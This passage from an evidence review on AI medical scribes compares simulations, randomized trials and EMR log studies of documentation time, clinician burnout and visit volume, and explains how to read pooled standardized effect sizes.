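But writing while listening also takes attention, and 12 of the 17 physicians interviewed by Huang and colleagues described a lighter mental load with a scribe. Some could look up a patient's history or place an order during the conversation instead of typing. One said that following a patient who wandered off topic made it easier to keep track of what information was still missing, while the physician with the short notes reported the opposite. Some scribes may also encourage doctors to think aloud, because the software can only record spoken reasoning.

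Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes: Are We Measuring What Matters?* that a clinician who summarizes a case is also deciding what is important and testing possible explanations. Handing that work to software might free the doctor's attention or change how the doctor thinks. They call for research into which of these happens and whether it affects patients.

The closest thing to an experiment is a Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026). In it, 104 first-year medical students each wrote a note after examining a standardized patient, and 47 of them then revised their notes after receiving an AI scribe's note of the same encounter. Raters who did not know which version they were reading gave the original and revised notes similar scores on nearly every element, including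 the assessment and plan. Only the section stating the patient's main complaint scored notably lower after revision, probably because the AI notes often left out how long the symptoms had lasted.

This result is mildly reassuring about the effect of reading a scribe's note, but it doesn't answer the main question, because the students had done their own thinking and writing before they saw the software's version. Talwalkar and colleagues say this order may explain why the scores barely changed, and they recommend studying the ordinary workflow, in which the AI note comes first.

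So far, the evidence that note-taking helps doctors think consists mostly of what a few doctors say about their own work, and nobody has shown that patients receive worse care when a scribe writes the notes. The Toronto recordings could provide more direct evidence than interviews. Because the cases test what a doctor asks, researchers could count how many of the relevant facts each physician drew out with and without a scribe. The result would be tentative, since the study had nine physicians and a fixed order of patients.

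### What the timing leaves out

The most important omission is the quality of the finished notes. A physician who accepts a draft without correcting it records almost no documentation time, even if the draft is wrong, while one who fixes every error records more time. Without knowing how good the finished notes were, a reader cannot tell how much of the 228 seconds saved came from better drafting and how much, if any, from insufficient checking.

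The article presents burnout as a reason to study scribes but does not measure it, and a 90-minute session with four fictional patients could hardly do so. The time saved might reduce burnout if it gave doctors shorter days or less hurried visits, but the simulation cannot show whether it would do either.

The figure also excludes referrals, billing and prescriptions. It is unclear how including them would change the saving. Some scribes can draft a referral letter from the conversation, which would save time that the study didn't count. But if a scribe drafts only the visit note, the other paperwork takes as long as before, and the percentage saved across all of a doctor's administrative work would be far below 69%.

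Asking patients for permission to record also takes time. One physician at a rural walk-in clinic, interviewed by Huang and colleagues, estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. Five minutes is more than the 228 seconds saved on documentation in Toronto. Regular patients should need much less explanation after the first visit. Murray and colleagues do not say whether physicians in the simulation had this conversation with the people playing the patients. If they did, it would count towards total encounter time but not documentation time.

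Physicians in the simulation had to finish each note on the spot, so the study also did not measure the time doctors spend writing notes at home in the evening, which is the work many of them most want to be rid of.

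## Randomized trials in working clinics

Trials in working clinics can follow doctors for weeks as they see their own patients and use their usual text shortcuts, and software logs can record the notes they write at night. But researchers cannot give every doctor the same four patients, as the Toronto team did, so they rely on random assignment instead.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which doctors get a scribe. With enough doctors, the groups should be similar in typing speed, patients and enthusiasm, and in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the scribe. In the Toronto study, the fixed order of visits mixed the scribe's effect with the effects of practice and of differences between the cases. A before-and-after comparison, like the Ontario field trial, can't separate the scribe's effect from that of anything else that changed over the same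 period.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compared two scribes with usual care, in which physicians documented as before. Among physicians with access to one of the scribes, Nabla, writing time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A before-and-after study would have shown a saving of 41 seconds. But the usual-care group also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so only about 23 of the 41 seconds can be attributed to Nabla.

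It is unclear why the usual-care group improved. Its physicians knew they were in a study of note-writing, which may have made them work faster, and the trial ran over the winter holidays, when the mix of visits may have been different.

### The UCLA trial

The UCLA team recruited 313 physicians through referrals from department leaders and emails to whole departments, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the article. Of these, 238 physicians from 14 specialties qualified. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a registry entry for a follow-up study, states that they had to hold at least one half-day clinic a week and that the team excluded trainees and anyone who used a human scribe.

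About a third of the physicians received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third received Nabla and a third continued with usual care, from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. The team used covariate-constrained randomization, which meant choosing at random from only the possible groupings that were well matched on time in notes, burnout score and clinic days per week.

The main outcome was the change in the logarithm of the time spent writing each note. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so a physician who goes from 10 minutes to 9 counts the same as one who goes from 2 minutes to 1 minute 48 seconds. Without logarithms, the slowest writers would dominate the average.

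In the table below, every row after the first gives the difference from usual care, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% of 24,696 | 29.5% of 23,653 |
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
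| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Nabla's estimated time saving was 9.5%, with an interval from a saving few physicians would notice to one of about a sixth. DAX made no clear difference, but the trial does not rule out a saving nearly as large as Nabla's estimate. The direct comparison favoured Nabla by 7.8%, with an interval from 15.5% to 0.1%, which is weak evidence that one product is faster than the other.

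Physicians also rated how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which Lukac and colleagues describe as "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. There was one report of harm or potential harm to a patient, which the team graded as mild. These ratings leave out any errors that the physicians failed to notice.

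### Being offered a scribe and using one

The UCLA trial's 9.5% is an average across all visits by physicians who had access to Nabla, including the roughly 70% in which they did not use it. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering physicians a scribe, while the Toronto simulation measured the effect of using one.

Trials normally keep the non-users in the average because comparing only the frequent users with the usual-care group would lose the balance that random assignment created. Frequent users may differ from physicians who rarely use a scribe. For example, they may write slowly or have patients whose visits suit the software.

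The average effect of an offer depends roughly on two numbers:

average cut = share of visits with the scribe × cut in those visits

A doctor who writes 20 notes a day at five minutes each spends 100 minutes on them. If a scribe cuts the time for each note by 40%, or two minutes, using it in every visit saves 40 minutes a day. Using it in only six of the 20 visits (30%) saves 12 minutes, which reduces total documentation time by 12%, even though the scribe still saves two minutes on each note it is used for.

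The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between UCLA and Toronto is due to low use. If Nabla had cut note time by Toronto's 69% wherever physicians used it, the group's average would have fallen by about 20%, which is above the trial's interval. With the 40% cut, which also counts waiting and reading, the fall would have been about 12%, close to the 9.5% observed. For DAX, a 40% cut would have meant a fall of about 13%, which is outside the interval. Low use could therefore explain most of the difference between the two studies for Nabla, but not for DAX.

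Running the formula in reverse suggests that Nabla cut writing time by about 32% (range 6% to 58%) in the visits where physicians used it, and that DAX cut it by about 5%. These estimates assume that notes written with a scribe would have taken an average amount of time without one, and that having a scribe did not change how physicians wrote their other notes. If physicians reserved the scribe for patients with long, complicated notes, the true cut in those visits was smaller than 32%.

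Fewer than 10% of patients declined, so refusals explain little of the low use. Some visits may have been unsuitable because the pilot was limited to English. For the rest, physicians presumably forgot to use the scribe, did not think it worth the trouble for a short visit, or preferred to write the note themselves.

A smaller trial tried to find out what happens when clinicians use a scribe more often. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) randomly assigned volunteers in community primary care and urgent care to DAX (25 clinicians) or to their usual methods (20) for three months. Use varied so much that the researchers afterwards divided the DAX group into three:

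| Share of visits with DAX | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Under 45% | 12 |
| 45% to 69.9% | 6 |
| 70% or more | 7 |

The seven heaviest users spent 1.4 minutes less on each note for problem-focused visits by the end of the study. The p-value was .38, so a change this large could easily have arisen by chance. Their notes also became 35% shorter, with the same p-value. The DAX group received a standard note template along with the software, and the template alone may have shortened the notes.

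According to the abstract, DAX can improve efficiency, especially for frequent users, but the difference is too small and uncertain to support that conclusion. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since the seven chose to use DAX heavily, perhaps because it was saving them time.

Trials can avoid this problem by assigning visits instead of clinicians. Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues tried this in public primary care centres in Catalonia (*Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, 2026). Patients who agreed to take part alternated between a consultation with a scribe called Relisten and an ordinary one. In the scribe consultations, clinicians wrote nothing until the conversation was over and then corrected the draft. This design could have measured the effect of using a scribe with real patients, which the UCLA trial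 did not measure.

An investigator in the study measured typing time in the ordinary consultations by listening to audio recordings. More than 80% of the recordings were unusable, mostly because they were incomplete. In the rest, typing took up 24% to 46% of the consultation.

Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues estimate that Relisten saved 49% to 57% of documentation time, but they call the calculation hypothetical and conclude that their study cannot show how much time the scribe saved. They compared the time clinicians spent reviewing drafts, 15.2% of the consultation's length, with an assumed 30% to 35% for manual documentation, based mainly on earlier research. That research also counted other work in the EMR, such as reading the chart and ordering tests, which a scribe does not remove. They also acknowledge that the developer, Recog Analytics, was not fully separate from data handling and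 analysis.

When assignment alternates, a clinician can know that the next participant will get the scribe and, perhaps without meaning to, let that influence whether they invite a patient with a complicated problem. Random assignment prevents this if the clinician learns the result only after the patient has agreed to take part.

### Time in notes and evening work in Wisconsin

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, ran a trial with fewer clinicians than UCLA's, but they used the scribe much more. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports 66 participants: 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners. All had to see at least 20 patients a week, complete the training and be willing to use the scribe, Abridge, which worked inside the EMR.

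The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants eventually got the scribe. They were randomly assigned to start in week 1, week 7 or week 13 of the 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the team chose this design because giving the software to all participants at once was impractical. The analysis adjusted for the time period so that general changes over the months would not count as an effect of the scribe. From week 13 onwards, however, there were no participants without the scribe to serve as a comparison group.

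Access to the scribe cut time in notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.55 hours, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This would be a cut of about 16% from the American average of 2.3 hours of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Wisconsin's starting level may have been different, so the percentage is only a guide.

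Median use was 71%, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which may help explain the larger saving. Dividing 16% by 71% gives a saving of about 22% on notes written with the scribe, well below the simulation's figures of 40% and 69%. One likely reason is that 56 of the 66 participants already used note templates before the trial, while the Toronto physicians had no text shortcuts.

The result for after-hours work is much less reliable. The first analysis found a fall of 0.50 hours a day, and *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, reports it as 30 minutes without a caveat. But the team had scaled each day's EMR use to an eight-hour working day, which produced some extreme values. For example, if a physician saw patients for one hour and did one hour of evening work, scaling would turn that evening hour into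 eight. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of observations, the fall shrank to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and was no longer statistically significant. A similar check on time in notes, which removed the top 0.5%, barely changed the result.

A trial at Duke University also found after-hours work largely unaffected. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteer clinicians use two scribes one after the other, in random order. The clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes per day in notes with product B than with product A (interval 1.50 to 4.87). Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the choice of participants and the timing of the study may explain the lack of change in after-hours work. A volunteer who already finishes most notes during the day, for instance, has little evening work to cut.

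Everyone in the Duke trial used a scribe, so it provides good evidence about which product was faster but much weaker evidence about how much time either saves compared with no scribe. The difference between the products, three minutes a day, is small next to the 22 minutes in Wisconsin. Together with the UCLA results, it suggests that the choice of product matters somewhat, but none of these trials can show which product is best now.

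AI drafts do not save time on every kind of document. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kyoto trial in which physicians wrote discharge papers for simulated patients. Physicians editing AI drafts finished summaries about 59 seconds faster than those writing from scratch, but referrals about 53 seconds slower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

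The size of the saving remains uncertain even when studies are combined. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a small average reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. It rates this evidence as low certainty.

### Burnout and workload

The trials found clearer improvements in how clinicians felt than in how long they spent on notes. In Wisconsin, the burnout score, which combined work exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.62. The average before the trial was 2.49.

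The share of Wisconsin participants with high work exhaustion also fell, from 56.1% before they had the scribe to 35.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the 0.44-point figure, which compares participants using the scribe with those still waiting for access.

Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose by only 0.14 points (95% interval, 0.004 to 0.28). The rise was not statistically significant at the trial's threshold of .025, which the team set by splitting the usual .05 between the two main outcomes to limit false positives. It would have been significant at .05, since the interval just excludes zero.

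In the UCLA trial, physicians assigned to the DAX scribe spent about as long on their notes as the usual-care group, but their burnout, task load and exhaustion scores improved at least as much as the Nabla group's. This result is puzzling if scribes relieve burnout mainly by saving time.

Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note, even if it takes as long. In interviews, Toronto-area physicians described a lighter mental load, as did clinicians in the Wisconsin study after its trial. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took the scribe away.

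The other possibility is that the surveys partly measured hope and disappointment, since everyone knew who had a scribe. Physicians who volunteer to try a new tool and get it may rate their work more kindly, while those who do not get it may rate theirs more harshly. This could produce similar gains for both products whether or not they saved time. Software logs are less prone to this bias because believing that a note took less time does not change the time recorded.

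Both explanations probably contribute. In Wisconsin the improvement did not clearly fade during the trial, which is some evidence against brief enthusiasm as the cause, but the later weeks had no comparison group. The Duke scores for personal and work-related burnout improved with both products, but there was no comparison group without a scribe. Lukac and colleagues treat their well-being results as secondary findings that need confirmation in larger trials at several centres.

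A trial could separate the two explanations by giving the comparison group something else its members might welcome, such as better templates and training in using them. If the scribe group still reported less exhaustion, disappointment in the comparison group would be a less likely cause.

### Limits of short trials with volunteers

A clinic that buys a scribe for everybody might see less use and save less time than a trial with volunteers. After its trial, UW Health extended Abridge to 556 clinicians, who used it for 64.2% of eligible notes, not far below the 71% among the trial's volunteers. However, clinicians who accept a licence are still not a random sample.

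Trials of two to six months are also too short to show what doctors and their employers do with the time saved. A clinic might book more patients, leaving the doctor's day as long as before. It would take studies lasting years to show whether fewer doctors quit or cut their hours.

Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 of a trial as in week 2, because the vendor can update it without notice. A published result is therefore an average over whichever versions the clinicians used. Afshar and Baumann's team checked the logs over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts.

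Rare harms are even harder to detect. UCLA physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. A serious error that happens once in 50,000 visits would probably not have appeared among them, but a large health system could expect several a year. Someone would also have to notice the error and report it.

None of the trials has shown whether AI scribes make patients healthier. Patients in the Catalan study gave their care average ratings of 4.35 to 4.70 out of 5, with no statistically significant differences between the groups, but ratings that high leave little room for improvement. UCLA has registered a plan to analyze patients' ratings of how well their physicians listened and explained things. The analysis will compare physicians by assigned group, whether or not they used the scribe in a given visit. The ISRCTN registry lists no results yet.

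## What software logs and direct observation show

Software logs cover far more clinicians than the trials do, because the EMR records their work automatically. But clinicians in log studies usually chose whether to use a scribe, so researchers have to separate the scribe's effect from differences between those who wanted one and those who did not.

### How EMR logs measure time

An EMR stores a time-stamped entry when a clinician clicks, types or scrolls. Software turns these entries into minutes and sorts them by activity, such as writing notes, placing orders or answering messages. It has to stop counting when the clinician turns away from the screen. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Epic, a widely used American EMR, in which counting stops after five seconds without activity.

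This rule probably makes scribes look slightly better than they are. Typing produces frequent log entries, but when a doctor reads a draft for 20 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard, the log may count only a few of those seconds. Since a scribe replaces typing with reading, some of the apparent saving may be uncounted reading time.

Logs can also overcount working time. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a University of Chicago study, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues warn that their Epic measures could not distinguish active use from time when the EMR was only open, for example while the clinician talked to the patient. This idle time occurs with and without a scribe, so it makes the percentage saved look smaller.

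An EMR's log does not record work done outside the EMR. The Chicago clinicians recorded visits with an app on their own phones and could review the draft there before moving it into the EMR. If they edited the draft in the app, that time would be missing from the results, which would overstate the saving. Pearlman and colleagues do not list this among the study's limitations.

Studies also define "after hours" differently. The Chicago study counted EMR time between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. on weekdays, and at any time on weekends and holidays. The largest log study counted time outside each clinician's scheduled hours. A doctor whose last appointment ends at 4 p.m. and who writes notes until 5 p.m. has done an hour of after-hours work by the second definition and none by the first.

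### The largest study

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues analyzed logs from 8,581 clinicians in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026. The clinicians worked at five American academic health systems: Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, UC San Francisco and UC Davis. These health systems introduced scribes from three vendors between June 2023 and August 2025. The study counted the 1,809 clinicians who received access as adopters from the date they received it, whether or not they used the software. At four of the five sites, eligible clinicians chose whether to get access.

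The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes an earlier study of 3,442 physicians whose numbers show how this works. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users:

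(4.8 − 5.3) − (4.7 − 5.0) = −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 minutes

The estimated saving from the scribe is therefore 12 seconds per visit instead of 30. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the users' slower start, and any change that affected everyone. It does not remove a change that would have happened only among the users anyway, so the method relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scribe.

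In the *JAMA* study, documentation time per eight hours of scheduled patient time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours among adopters and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among non-adopters. The difference between these changes is a saving of 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes, half of which comes from the increase among non-adopters. The full model, which adjusts for the clinician, the month and the number of visits, estimates a saving of 16.0 minutes.

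The comparison assumes that adopters would also have slowed down without a scribe. Mostly similar trends in the two groups before adoption support that assumption. About three-quarters of the non-adopters worked at Mass General Brigham, so events there could have distorted the comparison, but the savings were similar when Rotenstein and colleagues left that system out.

The table gives the change per eight scheduled hours, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Visits are per week.

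| Adopters | Documentation (minutes) | All EMR work (minutes) | After-hours work (minutes) | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −16.0 (−18.3 to −13.7) | −13.4 (−17.7 to −9.1) | −3.1 (−6.8 to +0.5) | +0.49 (+0.17 to +0.81) |
| Primary care | −26.9 (−31.7 to −22.1) | −25.0 (−33.1 to −16.9) | −3.4 (−10.2 to +3.4) | +0.18 (−0.47 to +0.83) |
| Medical specialties | −12.5 (−15.1 to −9.9) | −9.9 (−14.9 to −4.8) | −2.6 (−6.9 to +1.8) | +0.67 (+0.29 to +1.05) |
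| Surgical specialties | −7.0 (−12.8 to −1.2) | −2.8 (−15.1 to +9.5) | −5.1 (−15.9 to +5.6) | +0.37 (−0.28 to +1.01) |
| Scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 (−31.6 to −23.1) | −21.3 (−28.7 to −13.9) | −5.5 (−12.0 to +0.9) | +1.02 (+0.48 to +1.57) |

The 16 minutes saved is 10.0% of the adopters' starting documentation time. The article gives 11.7% in one place, which does not match its averages. Primary care clinicians saved about 15% and frequent users about 16%. Both groups also spent more time on documentation at the start than the average adopter, so they had more time to save.

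Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of adopters used a scribe in more than half of their visits. Some vendors could not supply usage data, so use was unknown for 452 of the 1,809 adopters. All 452 were counted as infrequent users, so the true share is probably higher. Among adopters whose use is known, the share is 43%.

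Total EMR time fell by less than documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on messages, test results and older records. That is plausible, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the savings may be the same size.

The finding of no significant change in after-hours work depends on how the data are analyzed. After-hours work fell significantly in three other versions of the analysis: one without Mass General Brigham, one without Davis, and one that used a different statistical method. Any effect is probably a few minutes a day.

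### Visits and revenue

Average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 for non-adopters. Adopters' visits fell less than expected, which is why the adjusted difference is a gain of 0.49 visits a week, or 1.7%.

At Medicare's 2025 rates, adoption was worth an extra $167 per clinician per month, with an interval from $87 to $248. None of the five systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. The money may have come from the additional visits, or from fuller notes that justified a higher billing level for the same visit. The estimate leaves out the cost of the software, so it doesn't show whether the extra money covers that cost.

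Other studies give little reason to expect many more appointments. The Chicago team found no significant change in the number of completed visits. A later study of 902 physicians and more than 1.6 million visits at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts found no gain in productivity, according to Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026). In the *JAMA* study, the interval for primary care runs from about half a visit fewer to almost one visit more per week. A health system that hopes scribes will shorten its waiting list would have to deliberately change its booking schedule.

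### Savings per visit

The University of Chicago offered a scribe to all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice professionals for three months in 2024. Pearlman and colleagues compared 125 who used it with 478 who did not. The two groups differed in several ways, including EMR skill, so the team weighted the comparison towards clinicians who could plausibly have ended up in either group. The weighted groups matched on sex, specialty, years in practice and earlier note-writing time, among other things. Scribe users spent 15.9% less time in notes (interval 10.4% to 21.2%), a saving of 1.8 minutes per appointment.

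A simpler before-and-after comparison in the same study shows a much smaller change. The users' median time in notes fell from 7.5 to 7.0 minutes, and the non-users' median also fell slightly. The typical user saved less than 1.8 minutes, but the two results are compatible because slow writers affect an average more than a median. Before the pilot, the users' average was 11.2 minutes, well above their median, so some of them were very slow.

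How often clinicians used the scribe made a large difference:

| Share of visits with the scribe | Median time in notes before (minutes) | Median during the pilot (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 42% to 80% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 18% to 42% | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Time did not change significantly below 18%. The heaviest users cut their time by about 35%, close to the 40% in Toronto when waiting and reading are included. But they had the longest notes to begin with and chose to keep using the software, so other clinicians would not necessarily save as much by using it more.

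The Beth Israel Lahey study found the same pattern. Physicians who enrolled in the scribe programme saved an average of 1.2 minutes per visit. Frequent users saved 2.5 minutes, while time per visit barely changed for those who rarely or never used it.

Preiksaitis and colleagues instead compared individual visits in Stanford's emergency department. The 100 physicians chose at each visit whether to use an AI scribe, and they used it in 18.2% of 10,344 visits. Documentation during the shift took 72.6 fewer seconds per visit with the scribe, or 28% less, after adjustment for the physician, the patient's age and urgency, and the area of the department. Like the Toronto simulation, the study measured the difference in documentation time for visits where the doctor used the scribe.

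The risk is that physicians used the scribe mainly for easy patients. Patients seen with the scribe were younger and less urgently ill, and 30% of them were telemedicine patients, compared with 10% of the others. The adjustment accounts for those differences but not for differences missing from the data, such as how clearly a patient explained the problem.

One of the team's checks suggests that scribe patients were not simply easier. If they had been, physicians should also have spent less time on orders and messages, and they mostly did not. A second check, which the article presents as evidence against a biased choice of patients, is much weaker. The team shuffled the scribe label at random among each physician's own visits 200 times and found an average effect near zero. Shuffling would give a result near zero even if physicians had used the scribe only for the easiest cases.

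Frequent and infrequent users in the emergency department saved about the same amount of time per scribe visit, 71.6 and 64.2 seconds respectively. This result differs from Chicago's because it covers only visits with the scribe, whereas the Chicago figures average over all of a clinician's visits. It suggests that frequent users elsewhere may save more because they use the scribe in more of their visits, not because they use it better.

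The emergency physicians also spent 9.1 seconds longer per visit on documentation after the shift, possibly to make final edits. Preiksaitis and colleagues estimate that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save 24 minutes. At the actual rate of use, the saving would be four to five minutes.

### Before-and-after studies

Several studies only compare clinicians before and after they started using a scribe. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii. For the 45 who used the scribe in at least 60% of their notes, time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a saving of 13.6 minutes a day. In surveys, the clinicians reported saving far more time than the logs recorded. TechTarget reports another study in which time in notes fell by 20.4%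 per appointment.

Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarizes a before-and-after study from September 2026 that covered several hospitals and professions. It also concludes that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. The hospital evidence is useful because nearly all the other evidence comes from outpatient clinics, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the change.

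The results differ most clearly by study design for evening work and late notes. The study in TechTarget's report found 30.0% less after-hours work, whereas the controlled comparisons in the *JAMA* study and at Chicago found no significant change overall. The Chicago data show how a before-and-after result can mislead. Scribe users' median time to close a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, but they had started well behind the non-users, whose median was 16.9 hours, and the difference was no longer significant in the weighted comparison.

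The Hawaii article concludes that the scribe reduced EMR work outside clinic hours, but the fall from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day was not statistically significant (p = .19).

More favourable results need careful reading too. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that clinicians there closed charts up to 39% faster and did up to 16.6% less after-hours work. "Up to" normally describes the best result among several groups or measures, so the average is probably lower. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts programme that reduced after-hours work within 50 days, but the programme combined AI drafts with a human virtual scribe. Doctors should have less to correct when another person has already worked on the draft.

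Notes may also become longer. In Hawaii they grew by 7%, and *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study reported in November that found longer notes along with a modest fall in median documentation time. But the emergency physicians' notes became about 690 characters shorter. Longer notes take the next clinician more time to read, and none of these studies subtracts that reading time from the saving. A shorter note is not necessarily better, since the missing text could be repetition or something the next doctor needs.

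### Timing real visits in Singapore

The Singapore study by Tan is the closest thing to a repeat of the Toronto simulation with real patients. In each study, researchers timed nine clinicians, each working both with and without a scribe.

Each Singapore clinician chose two clinic sessions no more than two weeks apart, one for the scribe and one for ordinary typing. Sessions had 8 to 15 patients. Four clinicians used the scribe in the first session and five in the second, so the effects of practice and fatigue should roughly cancel out, whereas in Toronto the manual visit always came first.

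The clinicians chose which session would have the scribe, though, so it wasn't randomly assigned. The team asked them to pick sessions with similar patients, and the proportion of new patients was nearly the same in both (31% without the scribe and 33% with it). A clinician could still have picked a lighter or heavier day for the scribe.

Five observers sat in the consulting rooms and timed events in a spreadsheet as they happened. Each clinician had the same observer in both sessions, so a habit such as starting the clock late would affect both measurements equally. The observers had practised together on mock consultations until they agreed on what to record. They could time each event only once, whereas the Toronto coders could replay the video and check each other's work. An observer in the room may also make a clinician work faster or look at the patient more, though this should apply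 to both sessions.

The scribe, Note Buddy, was the hospital's own software. It was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it was newer than most of the products in the Ontario project. It usually produced a draft in 10 to 30 seconds. It could handle conversations that mixed languages, and 15 of the 78 scribe consultations were in Mandarin or Malay. As in Toronto, clinicians had to transfer the note to the EMR themselves, and they had to finish it during or immediately after the visit.

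Documentation time fell by 0.8 minutes per consultation, with an interval from 3 seconds to 1.5 minutes. Over a session of 8 to 15 patients, that adds up to 6 to 12 minutes.

The two studies had similar starting points. Without a scribe, Singapore clinicians spent 318 seconds per visit at the computer, while in Toronto, typing during the visit plus everything after the conversation took 349 seconds. With a scribe, the Toronto figure fell to 209 seconds, but the Singapore figure fell only to 270.

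Some of that time probably went to other work, but Tan's observers did not time each task separately. If other work took 2 of the 5.3 minutes, for example, the scribe cut note-writing time by about 24%, still well below 40%.

### What a pooled figure of −0.72 means

Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, report that scribes shorten documentation outside emergency departments, with a standardized mean difference of −0.72 (interval −0.99 to −0.45). They took this figure from earlier work that pooled individual studies like these, and they credit two reviews, Zhao (2026) and Bracken (2025), in their summary of that evidence.

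Studies report time per note, per visit or per day, so reviewers cannot simply average the minutes. They first divide each study's difference by its standard deviation:

standardized mean difference = (average with a scribe − average without) / standard deviation

A value of −0.72 means the average time with a scribe is 0.72 standard deviations below the average without one. If times follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of visits without a scribe take longer than the average visit with one.

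This is not a 72% cut, and it does not correspond to any fixed number of minutes. The same calculation for four individual studies, using the spread without a scribe, gives very different values:

| Study | Time saved | Standard deviation | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16.0 minutes per eight hours | 106 minutes | −0.15 |
| Tan | 0.8 minutes per visit | 2.7 minutes | −0.30 |
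| Preiksaitis and colleagues | 72.6 seconds per visit | 183 seconds | −0.40 |
| Murray and colleagues | 228 seconds per visit | 90.5 seconds | −2.5 |

The Toronto value is very large partly because the physicians saved a lot of time and partly because they all saw the same four patients. Scripted cases keep the spread in times small, and dividing the time saved by a small spread gives a large value. Times vary much more in an ordinary clinic, where a physician may see a patient with a sore throat and a complicated cancer follow-up on the same morning.

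In the largest study, the pooled difference of −0.72 would mean saving 76 minutes per eight scheduled hours, almost five times what Rotenstein and colleagues found. It is therefore a poor guide to what a health system should expect.

Another meta-analysis, cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, pooled 14 of the 23 studies it reviewed and found nearly the same value, −0.71. The studies varied considerably and were generally of low quality. Both values are far larger than the −0.24 in the review of cognitive workload among health professionals. Pooling can't correct a bias that most of the studies share, and many of them followed volunteers without an adequate comparison group.

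### From 228 seconds to a working day

The Toronto simulation started from a realistic amount of documentation. A physician who saw 25 patients in a day, with visits as long as those in the simulation, would spend about 6.4 hours on visits, including the notes. Without a scribe, documentation would take 137 minutes of that, close to the American average of 2.3 hours per eight scheduled hours.

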